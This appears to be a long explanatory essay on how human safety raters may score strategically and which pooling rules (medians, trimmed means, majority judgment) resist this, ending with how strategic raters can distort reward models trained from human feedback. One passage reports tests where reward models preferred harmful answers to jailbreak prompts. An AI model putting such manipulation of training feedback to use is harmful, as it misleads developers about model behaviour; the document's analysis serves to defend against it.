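Laboratory experimenters can pay participants according to the result, which makes the participants' interests clear. Krumer and colleagues describe two experiments in which participants with different preferences reported numbers that determined how a budget was divided. In the first, by Puppe and Rollmann, participants were significantly more likely to report sincerely when the rule used the median of the reports than when it used the average. In the second, by Louis and colleagues, participants always misreported, but their reports moved closer to their real preferences as the rule discarded more of the extreme reports. Compared with the French voters, these participants had money at stake and openly conflicting interests. Safety raters, by contrast, are usually supposed to be judging a common question.

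Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, in *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, compared paid laboratory participants with French voters in 2012. The paid participants used different grading scales in much the same way, while the voters didn't. One explanation is that money makes people focus on how a score will affect the result, while people with nothing at stake focus more on what the score seems to mean.

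How hard the best strategy is to work out also matters. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* reports laboratory experiments in which a theory of rational self-interest predicted votes very well under single-round plurality and approval voting, but poorly in two-round elections. When the calculation became too demanding, people used rules of thumb or voted sincerely.

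Exaggerating a score is easy, but working out a dishonest ranking for an instant-runoff count is much harder, so people may well be more honest under instant-runoff voting, as Bouricius expected. This is a reason to doubt Smith's assumption that people would be equally strategic with scores and with rankings.

IVN's *Honest Voters Had a Clear Preference in 2016* (2017), an article from a voting-reform group, provides some evidence against strategic scoring. The group asked people how much they would honestly like each of nine candidates to become US president, then compared the answers with how they voted under several methods. Instant-runoff produced the most cases of people failing to give full support to their honest favourite, more even than plurality, while score and approval voting produced none. The group thought that some instant-runoff voters were confused, so these cases may be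 mistakes rather than strategy. The absence of such cases under score voting is also weak evidence of honesty, because giving a favourite less than the maximum never helps, and people could still have given false scores to the other candidates.

### What to expect from a safety panel

The share of strategic raters varies across these studies. Fully strategic grading was rare among French voters with nothing at stake, and the freeski judges' average bias was small even though they had a motive. Misreporting was normal in a laboratory where people's pay depended on the result. Smith's assumption that everyone exaggerates is probably far too pessimistic for a panel of contractors with no interest in the outcome, but it may not be for a panel of employees whose bonuses depend on a release.

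Even a small share of strategic raters can change the result. Suppose ten raters honestly consider an output a 6 and the threshold is an average of 7. If three of them give it a 10 instead, it passes with 7.2. On a panel of three, one such rater is enough. But if every rater added about 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the equivalent of the freeski judges' bias, the average would rise only to 6.04. So a few raters with a strong motive are a bigger risk to a developer than mild favouritism throughout the panel. A few raters pushing scores in one direction also resemble the internet carriers, whose strategy was one-sided, more than Smith's strategic elections.

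When a panel judges a single output, raters who want it released can each give it a 10 without coordinating. When raters choose among several outputs, they may have to agree on which one to support, and trading favours requires repeated contact. Recruiting raters independently and changing the panels often would make it harder to reach such agreements or trade favours.

Hiding raters' scores from one another gives limited protection in a threshold decision, because raters need little knowledge to manipulate it. It helps more when raters are choosing among outputs. In both tasks, hiding who made an output protects against the maker's employees and rivals, unless they recognise the style. It does not protect against advocates who object to the content.

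A developer could use the favouritism formula to check its own raters, but would need a lot of scores. Suppose a rater's scores typically differ from the panel's average by 2 points for reasons unrelated to any stake. For favouritism of half a point to be twice its standard error, the rater would have to score about 128 outputs in which they have a stake and another 128 in which they don't. A contractor who rates hundreds of outputs could provide enough data, but an outside expert who rates 30 could shift every score by half a point without being noticed.

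## Which pooling rules withstand strategic scores for a single output?

The election simulations don't cover threshold decisions, because a single output has no competitors. To analyse strategy here, we need to assume something about what raters want. The simplest assumption is that each rater likes the pooled score less the further it moves, in either direction, from the score they think the output deserves. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. A rater who thinks an output deserves a 3 prefers a pooled score of 4 to one of 5, and a 2 to a 1.

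### How raters pull an average

Suppose five raters think an output deserves scores of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, and the developer releases it if the mean score is at least 4.5.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All report their views | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 4.6 | Release |
| Only Rater 1 is strategic | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 4.4 | Block |
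| All are strategic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | Block |

Rater 1, whose true view is 1, finds the honest mean of 4.6 far too high and can lower it by reporting a 0. This moves the mean by only 0.2 points, but that changes the decision. Raters gain by scoring below their true view if it is lower than the result they expect, and above it if it is higher. Rater 1 therefore only has to expect a result above 1 to know which way to lie.

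LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, gives the best report for a rater who does know the other scores. With n raters it is

report = n × own view − sum of the other reports

or the nearest end of the scale if this falls outside it. For Rater 3, when the others are honest, the formula gives 5 × 3 − 20 = −5, so the best report is 0. For Rater 4 it gives 5 × 8 − 15 = 25, so the best report is 10.

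If all five raters apply the formula, they report 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and none of them wants to change their report again. The two high raters raise their scores, but their views are already near the top of the scale, so they add only three points in total. The three low raters remove six, so the mean falls to 4.

Sometimes one rater gets exactly the result they want. LeGrand's example uses five critics' ratings of the 1983 film *Videodrome*: 4, 7, 8, 8 and 8.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The honest mean is 7.16. If all the critics revise their scores at once, they move to 0, 6.2, 10, 10 and 10. The second critic, the only one not at an end of the scale, then drops to 5. This brings the mean to exactly 7, the second critic's honest rating, and no critic can then bring the mean closer to their own honest rating by changing their score.

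### The fixed points behind a strategic average

LeGrand proves that such a resting point always exists, and that if there are several, they all have the same mean. Once the scores have settled, everyone who wants a higher result reports 10 and everyone who wants a lower one reports 0. If nobody's view equals the result, the mean is therefore 10 times the share of raters who want a higher one. In the example, two of the five raters want more than 4, and two fifths of 10 is 4. A higher result would need more raters reporting 10, but fewer raters would have views above it, so no other result fits.

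With five raters who all report 0 or 10, the mean can only be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The four values between the ends act as fixed points. The strategic mean is the median (the middle value) of the five views and these four points:

1, 2, 2, 3, **4**, 6, 8, 8, 9

*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) proves that this works in general, including when voters have unequal weights. If Rater 3's view were 4.5 instead of 3, the middle value would be 4.5. Rater 3 would get that result by reporting 2.5, and the output would narrowly pass.

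In a later paper, Renault and Trannoy calculate that when a large panel's honest mean is in the middle of the scale, strategic scoring can move it up or down by about a fifth of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, an honest mean of 5 could become anything from about 3 to 7. The upper extreme occurs when about 71% of the raters think the output deserves a 7.1 and the rest think it deserves a 0. The honest mean is 5, but if the 71% all report 10 and the rest still report 0, the mean rises to 7.1.

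### Moulin's theorem

A developer could ask raters for their honest views and work out the strategic mean for them, so they would have no reason to score strategically themselves. In the example, the developer would take the median of the raters' views and the fixed points 2, 4, 6 and 8. Rater 3 would like a result below 4, but lowering a 3 to a 0 doesn't change the median. Rater 4 can't change it by raising an 8 to a 10 either.

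This rule belongs to a family that Hervé Moulin described in 1980. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah restate his theorem in *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (2016). A rule that treats all raters alike and always gives a result between the lowest and highest reports is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences if and only if it is a generalised median, which means the median of the n reports and n − 1 numbers fixed in advance. These numbers are usually called phantoms because they work like the ballots of imaginary voters. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) adds that dropping the requirement about the lowest and highest reports allows n + 1 phantoms.

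The theorem rules out the mean, and any weighted or corrected version of it, as a strategyproof rule. It still allows many other rules, because the phantoms can go anywhere. These are some of the possibilities with five raters.

| Phantoms | Rule | Result for views 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | Plain median | 3 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | Evenly spaced phantoms | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | Second-lowest score | 2 |
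| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Lowest score (veto) | 1 |

The veto and the second-lowest score, which did well earlier when a few raters noticed a hidden hazard, are therefore strategyproof too.

Under the plain median, none of the five raters can get a result they prefer by changing their score. Raters 1 and 2 want a result below 3, but their scores are already below 3, so lowering them has no effect and moving them above 3 would raise the median. Raters 4 and 5 want a result above 3, but raising their scores has no effect and moving them below 3 would lower the median. Rater 3 already has the result they want.

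When the number of raters is even, the usual method of averaging the two middle scores isn't strategyproof. With views of 2, 4, 8 and 9, the result is 6, but the rater whose view is 8 can raise it to 6.5 by reporting a 9. Either taking the lower of the two middle scores or adding one fixed score to the panel solves this. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that adding the fixed score gives an estimate at least as accurate whenever the raters' views are spread symmetrically around their average.

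If every rater gives either a 0 or a 10, the rule with evenly spaced phantoms returns the mean. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) shows that, for dividing a budget between two uses, no other strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and responds smoothly to their reports has this property. The result also applies to scores, because a score from 0 to 10 is mathematically the same as a share of a budget.

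LeGrand also used critics' ratings of more than 4,000 films to find the phantoms that come closest to the honest mean. The best fit was close to what strategic raters would produce if they could report anything from −10 to 20, which for five raters puts the phantoms at 0, 2, 8 and 10. The result typically differed from the honest mean by only about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But critics often broadly agree about a film. For the divided panel in the example, where the honest mean is 4.6, these phantoms give a 3, while evenly spaced phantoms give a 4.

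### What the median gives up

A strategyproof rule must ignore much of what raters report. The plain median would still be 3 if Raters 4 and 5 both gave the output a 4 instead of an 8 and a 9, or if Raters 1 and 2 both gave it a 0. If nine raters give an output a 9 and a tenth, who sees a hazard, gives it a 0, the median is still 9. LeGrand objects that the median allows a majority to tyrannise the rest. With scores of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, the median is 0, as it would be without the last two raters.

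Renault and Trannoy show that a minority often does better under the mean, even when everyone is strategic. It is certain to if its share of the votes is larger than the median as a share of the scale. In the example, Raters 4 and 5 are 40% of the panel and the median is at 30% of the scale, so they prefer the strategic mean of 4 to the median of 3. Two raters who saw a danger that three colleagues had missed would also do better under the mean. If the views were 9, 8, 7, 2 and 1, the median would be 7 and the strategic mean 6, so if scores below 7 led to a block, the output would be blocked only under the mean.

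The median minimizes raters' total dissatisfaction if each rater's dissatisfaction is the distance between their view and the result. In the example, the total distance is 14 points for the median of 3 and 15.6 for 4.6, the mean of the honest scores, so the mean has a regret of 1.6. This advantage matters little if the scores are estimates of risk.

When raters are honest, the median is usually a less accurate estimate than the mean. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the median's variance is about π/2, or 1.57, times the mean's, according to Caragiannis and colleagues. The median of 16 raters is then about as accurate as the mean of 10. This loss of accuracy is modest, and the median may even be more accurate if a few raters make very large errors.

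The median can be much further from the mean when views are lopsided. If slightly more than half of a very large panel gives an output a 0 and the rest give it a 10, the mean is just under 5 but the median is 0. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the best strategyproof rules have a worst-case error of a quarter of the scale in very large panels, compared with half the scale for the median. Evenly spaced phantoms achieve this, and their worst case is a panel in which half the raters give a 5 and half give a 0, so that the mean is 2.5 and the result is 5.

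### With a pass mark, a generalised median counts votes

A developer who only needs to decide whether to release an output loses even more information. The median of five scores meets the 4.5 threshold exactly when at least three raters give the output 4.5 or more. How far each score is above or below the threshold makes no difference.

The same is true of every generalised median. The result reaches the line if at least n of the 2n − 1 numbers do. The phantoms are fixed, so they determine how many raters must score the output at or above the line, and the developer knows that number in advance. With five raters and a line at 7, the plain median requires three, evenly spaced phantoms require four because only the phantom at 8 is above the line, and the veto requires all five.

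A developer could just as well ask each rater whether the output meets the standard, and set the required number of votes according to how often raters miss hazards and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The graded scores would still be useful for spotting disagreement and deciding what to review. But when the threshold is 4.5, no strategyproof rule of this kind can give a 0 more weight than a 4 in the decision. The mean does give a 0 more weight, so raters can gain by reporting a 0 when they mean a 4.

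### When the proof doesn't apply

Many raters will care only about whether the output is released, not about its exact score. This does no harm if the score they think it deserves is on the side of the release threshold they want. Under the median, a rater who thinks the output deserves a 3 and wants it blocked can't do better than report a 3. Caragiannis and colleagues use a definition of single-peaked preferences that allows for such raters, because it lets them be indifferent between results on the same side.

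A rater who disagrees with the pass threshold can still gain by misreporting under the median. Suppose five raters think an output deserves 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9, and it passes if the median is at least 4.5. Honest scores give a median of 5, so the output passes. If the middle rater thinks nothing below a 6 should be released, they can block the output by reporting a 4. The median still gives the decision that most of the panel wants, but the score of 4 doesn't match how safe any rater thinks the output is.

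An employee who privately gives the company's output a 5 but wants it released is in the same position. In the terms of the theorem, this rater's ideal result is a 10, so reporting a 10 counts as honest. A strategyproof rule removes the reason to misstate the result one wants, but it can't make people want the result that matches their assessment. The median still limits the damage. In the earlier example, three of ten raters changed their 6s to 10s and raised the mean to 7.2, but the median would have stayed at 6. At least half the panel would have to do the same to change the median.

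The proof also fails if a rater's preferences have more than one peak. Suppose three raters score an output, and a borderline result would lead to a long, expensive review. The first two report a 2 and a 5. The third thinks the output deserves an 8, but would rather see it rejected with a 2 than stuck in review with a 5. An honest 8 makes the median 5, whereas a 0 makes it 2, so the third rater gains by lying.

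*Facility Location Games with Scaling Effects* (2024) studies where to put a public facility when people want it nearby but how well it serves them also depends on the site. Their preferences can then have several peaks. The paper proves that, in this case, a generalised median is strategyproof only if the phantoms are all in the same place and outvote the people, which means the rule ignores the reports.

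Some developers collect two scores for each output, such as the likelihood of harm and its severity. LeGrand notes that taking the median of each scale separately is still strategyproof. This assumes that what a rater wants on one scale doesn't depend on the result for the other. Another approach is to plot each pair of scores as a point and choose the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, but raters can manipulate it. In LeGrand's example, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, four raters hold the views (4, 0), (4, 10), (6, 0) and (6, 10), and the result is (5, 5). If the last rater reports (4, 10) instead, the result moves to (4, 10), which is much closer to that rater's real view.

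### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

A trimmed mean drops some of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. It is a compromise between the mean and the median when raters are honest, but its benefit is smaller than it seems when they are strategic.

Under a plain mean of n scores, a single rater can move the result by at most 10/n points, which is 2 points with five raters, 1 with ten and 0.1 with a hundred. If the honest mean is further than that from the line, no single rater can push the result across it. Trimming has no such simple limit, because one rater's influence depends on what the others report. The next table shows the range of results that the fifth member of a panel can produce by reporting any score from 0 to 10.

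| Scores of the other four | Mean | Mean of the middle three | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5.2 to 7.2 | 6.3 to 6.7 | 6 to 7 |
| 1, 2, 8, 9 | 4 to 6 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 2 to 8 |

When the other raters agree, trimming removes most of one rater's influence. When they are split, trimming gives that rater more influence than the plain mean does, and the median gives more still. In a split panel, the median removes the motive for strategic scoring, but a bribed or careless rater in the middle can do more damage under the median than under the other two rules.

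Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, assumed that every rater is strategic and looked for outcomes in which no group of raters could all gain by changing their reports together. Unless the rule discards everything but the median, all raters still report 0 or 10, except possibly one whose view matches the result. In the example with views of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, the reports are again 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. Dropping one 0 and one 10 leaves a mean of 3.3, whereas honest reports trimmed the same way would give 4.3.

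This result is also the median of the views and some fixed points, now 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. As the developer trims more, the fixed points move towards the ends of the scale, and the strategic result moves away from the middle and towards the median view.

Louis and colleagues tested this on 135 students, in groups of five. Each student had an ideal number from 1 to 100 and earned more money the closer the group's result came to it. Everyone knew the others' ideal numbers, watched their reports on screen and could change their own report for at least 20 seconds. The table shows the average distance of the groups' results from the strategic prediction and from the results that honest reports would have given.

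| Rule | Distance from the strategic prediction | Distance from the honest result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Mean of the middle three | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Median | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The two predictions are the same for the median. Under the other two rules, most reports were at the ends of the scale. Trimming made reports more honest, but not by enough to offset its other effects. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), adds that trimming raised the average payoff. This fits with the fact that the median minimizes total distance.

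The students had much better information than most safety raters. The freeski judges became less biased after officials began dropping the extreme scores, although this could have been chance. Trimming may work better on mildly biased raters who are somewhat embarrassed to show it than on people who are openly trying to win.

### Median grades for choosing among outputs

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed using medians in elections too. In their method, majority judgment, voters grade each candidate on a scale of words such as "excellent" and "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. A further rule breaks ties, which are common when the scale is short.

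In the earlier three-rater example, the lie that worked under range voting fails under majority judgment. The honest medians are 5 for output A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so B wins. Rater 1's false scores of 10, 0 and 0 made A win on total score, but they don't change the medians, because Rater 1's honest 9 for A was already above A's median and the honest 6 for B was already below B's.

But a rule that is strategyproof for each output's score may not be strategyproof for the choice between outputs. LeGrand shows this with three voters, who score three options from 0 to 10 as follows:

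| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Median | 6 | 7 | 3 |

B wins, although Voter 1 prefers A. If Voter 1 gives B a 5 instead of a 7, B's median falls to 5 and A wins. The assumption behind the proof doesn't hold because Voter 1 now wants B's score to be lower than A's, rather than accurate. Under range voting, B leads A by 18 to 14, but Voter 1 can still make A win by giving A a 10 and B a 0.

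Majority judgment can withstand exaggeration that would change the result under range voting. Suppose 55 of 100 voters score X at 60 and Y at 59 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other 45 do the reverse. Under range voting, X leads by ten points in total, so a single Y supporter can overturn the result by giving Y 100 and X 0. Under majority judgment, X wins with a median of 60 to Y's 59, and Y's supporters cannot change either median by exaggerating.

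Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, argues that the advantage can be much smaller. Darlington constructs elections that one candidate would win by a 10% margin if everyone voted sincerely, but where strategic voting by 1% of voters can change the result under range voting, and by 1.4% under majority judgment. The examples are artificial, and Darlington favours a Condorcet method over both, but they show that medians offer no general guarantee against strategic voting. In Smith's simulations, averages also generally did better than medians when voters on all sides were strategic. Majority judgment is most useful against a few raters who exaggerate in one direction, provided their honest scores were already on that side of the median.

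### Raters who only want the right answer

Even raters who only want an accurate result may misreport. Suppose an output needs a mean score of 4.5 to pass, and a rater thinks it deserves a 4 but knows that four lenient colleagues will each give it a 5.5. An honest 4 would make the mean 5.2, and the output would pass. Reporting a 0 instead lowers the mean to 4.4, which blocks the output.

This may well be the right decision, but the developer now has a false score on record. If the developer also corrects for leniency by subtracting 1.5 points from each of the other four scores, the mean falls to 3.2, because the developer and the rater have both corrected for the same bias. Under the median, the result is 5.5 whatever the rater reports, so the output passes.

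When one rater exaggerates, the others may respond. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) studies people who each have private information and send a number to a decision-maker, who acts on the average. As the title suggests, some exaggerate and others exaggerate in the opposite direction to compensate.

Even a simple vote can give people with the same goal a reason to misreport. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about the risk from a virus that applies equally well to a safety panel. Suppose each rater sees a warning sign in 90% of dangerous outputs and 40% of safe ones. Five raters vote, and three votes for "dangerous" block the output. Dangerous and safe outputs are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

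A rater's vote matters only if the other four are split two against two. Such a split is about seven times as likely for a safe output as for a dangerous one, because nearly every rater would see a warning sign in a dangerous output. The rater's own warning sign raises the odds of danger by a factor of only 2.25. So if the vote matters, the output is probably safe, and a rater who wants the panel to be right should vote "safe" despite having seen a warning sign.

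| How the panel votes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| All five honest, three votes to block | 84% |
| One always votes "safe", three votes to block | 88% |
| Two always vote "safe", three votes to block | 83% |
| All five honest, four votes to block | 92% |

One strategic rater makes the panel more accurate, but a second rater using the same strategy undoes the benefit. If all five used it, the panel would never block anything. The developer can do better by requiring four votes to block, because these raters raise so many false alarms. Under that rule, no rater can make the panel more accurate by voting against what they saw, provided the others are honest.

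Han and colleagues are more optimistic about strategy in large groups. They prove that if no group of voters can gain much by changing their votes together, a large electorate almost always makes the decision that most of its members would want if they knew the facts. Honest voting achieves this only if the number of votes required suits the voters' information. We can't rely on that theorem for a panel as small as five, whose members may also have no way to coordinate.

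Raters who share a goal can also get stuck voting in a way that serves it badly. Xia (2016), in *Quantitative Extensions of the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Strategic Agents*, describes four voters who all want to identify which of four options is correct. Those whose evidence points to the first or second option vote for the first, and those whose evidence points to the third or fourth vote for the fourth. No voter can help by switching alone, since a single vote for the second or third option would never make it win. The group therefore never picks the correct option when it is the second or third. But Xia also proves that, in a broad class of models where the evidence is equally reliable for every option, honest voting is stable under plurality. Raters who expect their colleagues to be honest then have no reason to vote against their own evidence.

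## What happens when strategic ratings train a model?

When ratings train a model, a false score can affect answers that nobody rated, whereas in a choice among outputs or a threshold decision it affects only the outputs under review. The developer fits a reward model to the ratings and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn more reward. Nearly all of those answers are unrated. If a rater marks down every answer that tells the user to see a doctor, the reward model may learn to score such advice low, and the chatbot may then give it less often, even for illnesses that the ratings never covered.

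A plain average limits how far one rater can move an answer's score, but a reward model has no such simple limit, because its reward for one answer depends on what it has learned from ratings of other answers.

### Standard training works like a Borda count

In the usual method, raters see two answers and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number u and assumes that a rater picks answer a over answer b with probability

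e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that these rewards rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, given enough data and if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. An answer's reward is higher the more often raters prefer it to the alternatives, regardless of how strongly they prefer it.

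In the earlier example with three raters, two prefer B to A and all three prefer B to C, so B gets the highest reward. A and C each win a third of their comparisons, so the reward model gives them the same reward, although A's total utility is 18 and C's is 11.

If the developer collects scores instead and fits the reward model by least squares, the model learns each answer's average score, which ranks the answers in the same order as adding up their scores. Smith's results are therefore closer to an argument against standard training on comparisons than for it, since with five candidates the Borda count had at least about twice the regret of range voting. But Smith's honest voters stretch their scores to fill the scale, and fitting a reward model to raw scores omits that step.

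Training on scores and training on comparisons rank answers in the same order if raters' departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. The rankings can differ when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 point to each of the other 80%, who would rather read something else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so training on scores favours including it, but training on comparisons favours leaving it out because 80% of students prefer that.

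Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average utility. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a method responds to strong feelings, a strategic rater can exploit it by pretending to have them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half.

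They then trained a model that estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer and judged answers by the bottom 1% of that range. One version preferred the harmful answer for 13% of the prompts, down from 32% when they used its average reward, and was just as accurate about helpfulness. A serious objection then counts for more than it does in an average, as it would with a veto or a low percentile of the raters' scores.

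### How one rater can mislead the training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse raters who respond to the comparisons strategically. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as how clearly it warns the user. Each of the k raters has a weight for every feature, and an answer's utility for a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that rater's weight for it. The developer wants the chatbot behaviour with the highest average utility across raters. A strategic rater chooses between answers using weights that differ from their true ones.

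In the simplest example, Rater 1 cares only about feature 1 and Rater 2 only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has half a unit of each feature. Answer B has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. A's total utility is 1 and B's is 0.75. If Rater 1 pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, A's reported total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins. Rater 1 then gains 0.25 in true utility and Rater 2 loses 0.5.

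A second example is much worse. In this version, there are 11 raters and no weight can exceed 10. Ten raters care only about clear warnings, and the eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain brand, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points, but the eleventh rater pretends to care only about them, with a weight of 10.

| | Warnings | Brand mentions | Bullet points | True total utility | Total after the lie |
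|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 9.95 |

The developer now trains the chatbot to answer like B, which loses 99% of the possible utility so that one rater can gain 0.1. The loss approaches 100% as the number of brand mentions in B falls. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The method they analyse, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's weights and maximises the total. They assume unlimited comparisons from every rater, so a lack of data does not cause the failure.

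Raters who only pick between answers can still exaggerate their preferences by choosing more consistently than those preferences warrant. Under the formula for comparisons, someone with a weight of 1 on warnings picks answer A over an answer with none of these features about 73% of the time, while someone with a weight of 10 on bullet points picks the answer with more of them almost every time. The eleventh rater can therefore fake a strong preference by always picking the answer with more bullet points.

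The lie works because the other ten raters' preferences are so mild that their weights add up to only 10. If they also had weights of 10, A would win by 99 to 9.95. The honest internet carriers were vulnerable for the same reason. Rescaling each rater's weights to the same overall size would defeat this lie, but it has the same drawback as scaled scoring.

### Why a strategyproof method can be k times worse

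A developer might respond by looking for a training method that gives raters no reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method, however much data it has, will sometimes achieve only 1/k of the best possible total utility, where k is the number of raters.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers elections where voters may rank the candidates in any order, at least three candidates can win, and the voting rule involves no chance. The only strategyproof rule for such elections is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem by treating each candidate as an answer with its own feature. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so the theorem applies to it.

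Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 10 to that rater. All ten have the same second choice, worth 9.9 to each of them, and every other answer is worth 0. The shared second choice has a total utility of 99, but a dictator would pick their own favourite, which has a total utility of 10.

Picking the dictator by lottery doesn't help, since every rater's favourite has the same low total. The only other strategyproof rules choose between two answers fixed in advance, or use a lottery that includes such rules. If there are many possible answers, the shared second choice is unlikely to be one of those two.

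Range voting isn't strategyproof, but it does very well here. If all the raters exaggerate by giving 10 to every answer above their own average and 0 to the rest, each gives 10 to both their favourite and the shared second choice. The second choice wins with 100 points, against 10 for each favourite. The theorem is therefore about the harm done by removing every incentive to lie, which can be greater than the harm the lies would do.

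### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an assumption. The chatbot must be able to have more or less of each feature independently of the others. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable.)

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
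2. Work out a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and find all the medians that are possible within the margins of error.
4. Rate each possible chatbot behaviour by its utility under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the behaviour with the highest rating.

Suppose five raters' weights on advice to see a doctor are −2, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The median is 1.5, and if its whole margin of error is above zero, the method makes the chatbot give as much of this advice as it can. The first rater can't change that by reporting −10, because the median would still be 1.5. The lie about bullet points also fails, because ten of the 11 raters give them no weight and the median stays at 0.

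If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof. With limited data, an estimation error can turn a small positive median into a negative one, so raters may still gain a little by exaggerating. The gain is at most about

constant × κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the remaining incentive does little harm, because raters have no reason to reverse a preference, only to overstate it.

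The guarantee about the chatbot's quality is weaker. Its average utility falls short of the best behaviour's by at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each, leaving out constants, logarithms and another coverage term. The second part grows in proportion to k, so a panel ten times as large needs a hundred times as many comparisons from each rater to keep that part constant.

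The first part shrinks as the panel grows, but only if the median weight approaches the average weight. The proof assumes this for any well-behaved distribution of weights, but it is false for lopsided ones. In the Pell Grant example, the average weight is 1.2 and the median is −1, so the method would make the chatbot leave out the information however many students the developer asked. It would also make the chatbot leave out a warning if a fifth of the raters recognised a grave danger and the rest found the warning slightly annoying.

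The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful for safety. More detailed instructions can make an answer both more useful and more dangerous, and a chatbot can't always provide the usefulness without the danger. The paper is purely theoretical.

### What real preferences suggest

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, come closest to measuring how much a strategyproof method loses on average. In their model, a chatbot answers many questions, each with two possible answers. With only two answers, strategyproof rules other than dictatorship are possible, such as a majority vote on every question. They tested a rule that picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater prefers. Raters have no reason to lie, because their preference matters only if they are picked, and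 then they get the answer they prefer.

They calculated the results using real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot choices came from 2,387 people. On all four datasets, the strategyproof rule lost only a limited share of the highest possible total utility, and it lost less where people agreed more. In theory the rule can lose nearly all of that utility when a few people care a great deal about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, as with the Pell Grants, but that pattern didn't arise in their data. Still, some people were worse off than if the chatbot had answered at random.

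Wojtowicz and colleagues assumed that people choose sincerely, so their results don't show how much damage strategic raters do to ordinary training. But the results do prove that when a developer pools all the comparisons without recording who made them, the trained chatbot on average serves people as well as one that picks a rater at random for each question and copies that rater's choice, inconsistencies included. Raters can therefore gain by seeming more certain than they are, but each rater's influence is limited to their share of the comparisons.

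In the example with 11 raters, suppose the developer trains on pooled comparisons between A and B. With honest raters, the chatbot gives answer A about 71% of the time. If the eleventh rater always picks B, that share falls only to 66%. Pooling works better here because it gives every rater the same number of votes, whereas estimating each rater's weights separately lets one very consistent rater outweigh ten hesitant ones.

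This limit applies to how often the chatbot gives each answer, and only if the chatbot faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. A developer who trains the chatbot to always give the answer with the highest reward loses much of the protection, because a small change in the rewards can then reverse the answer.

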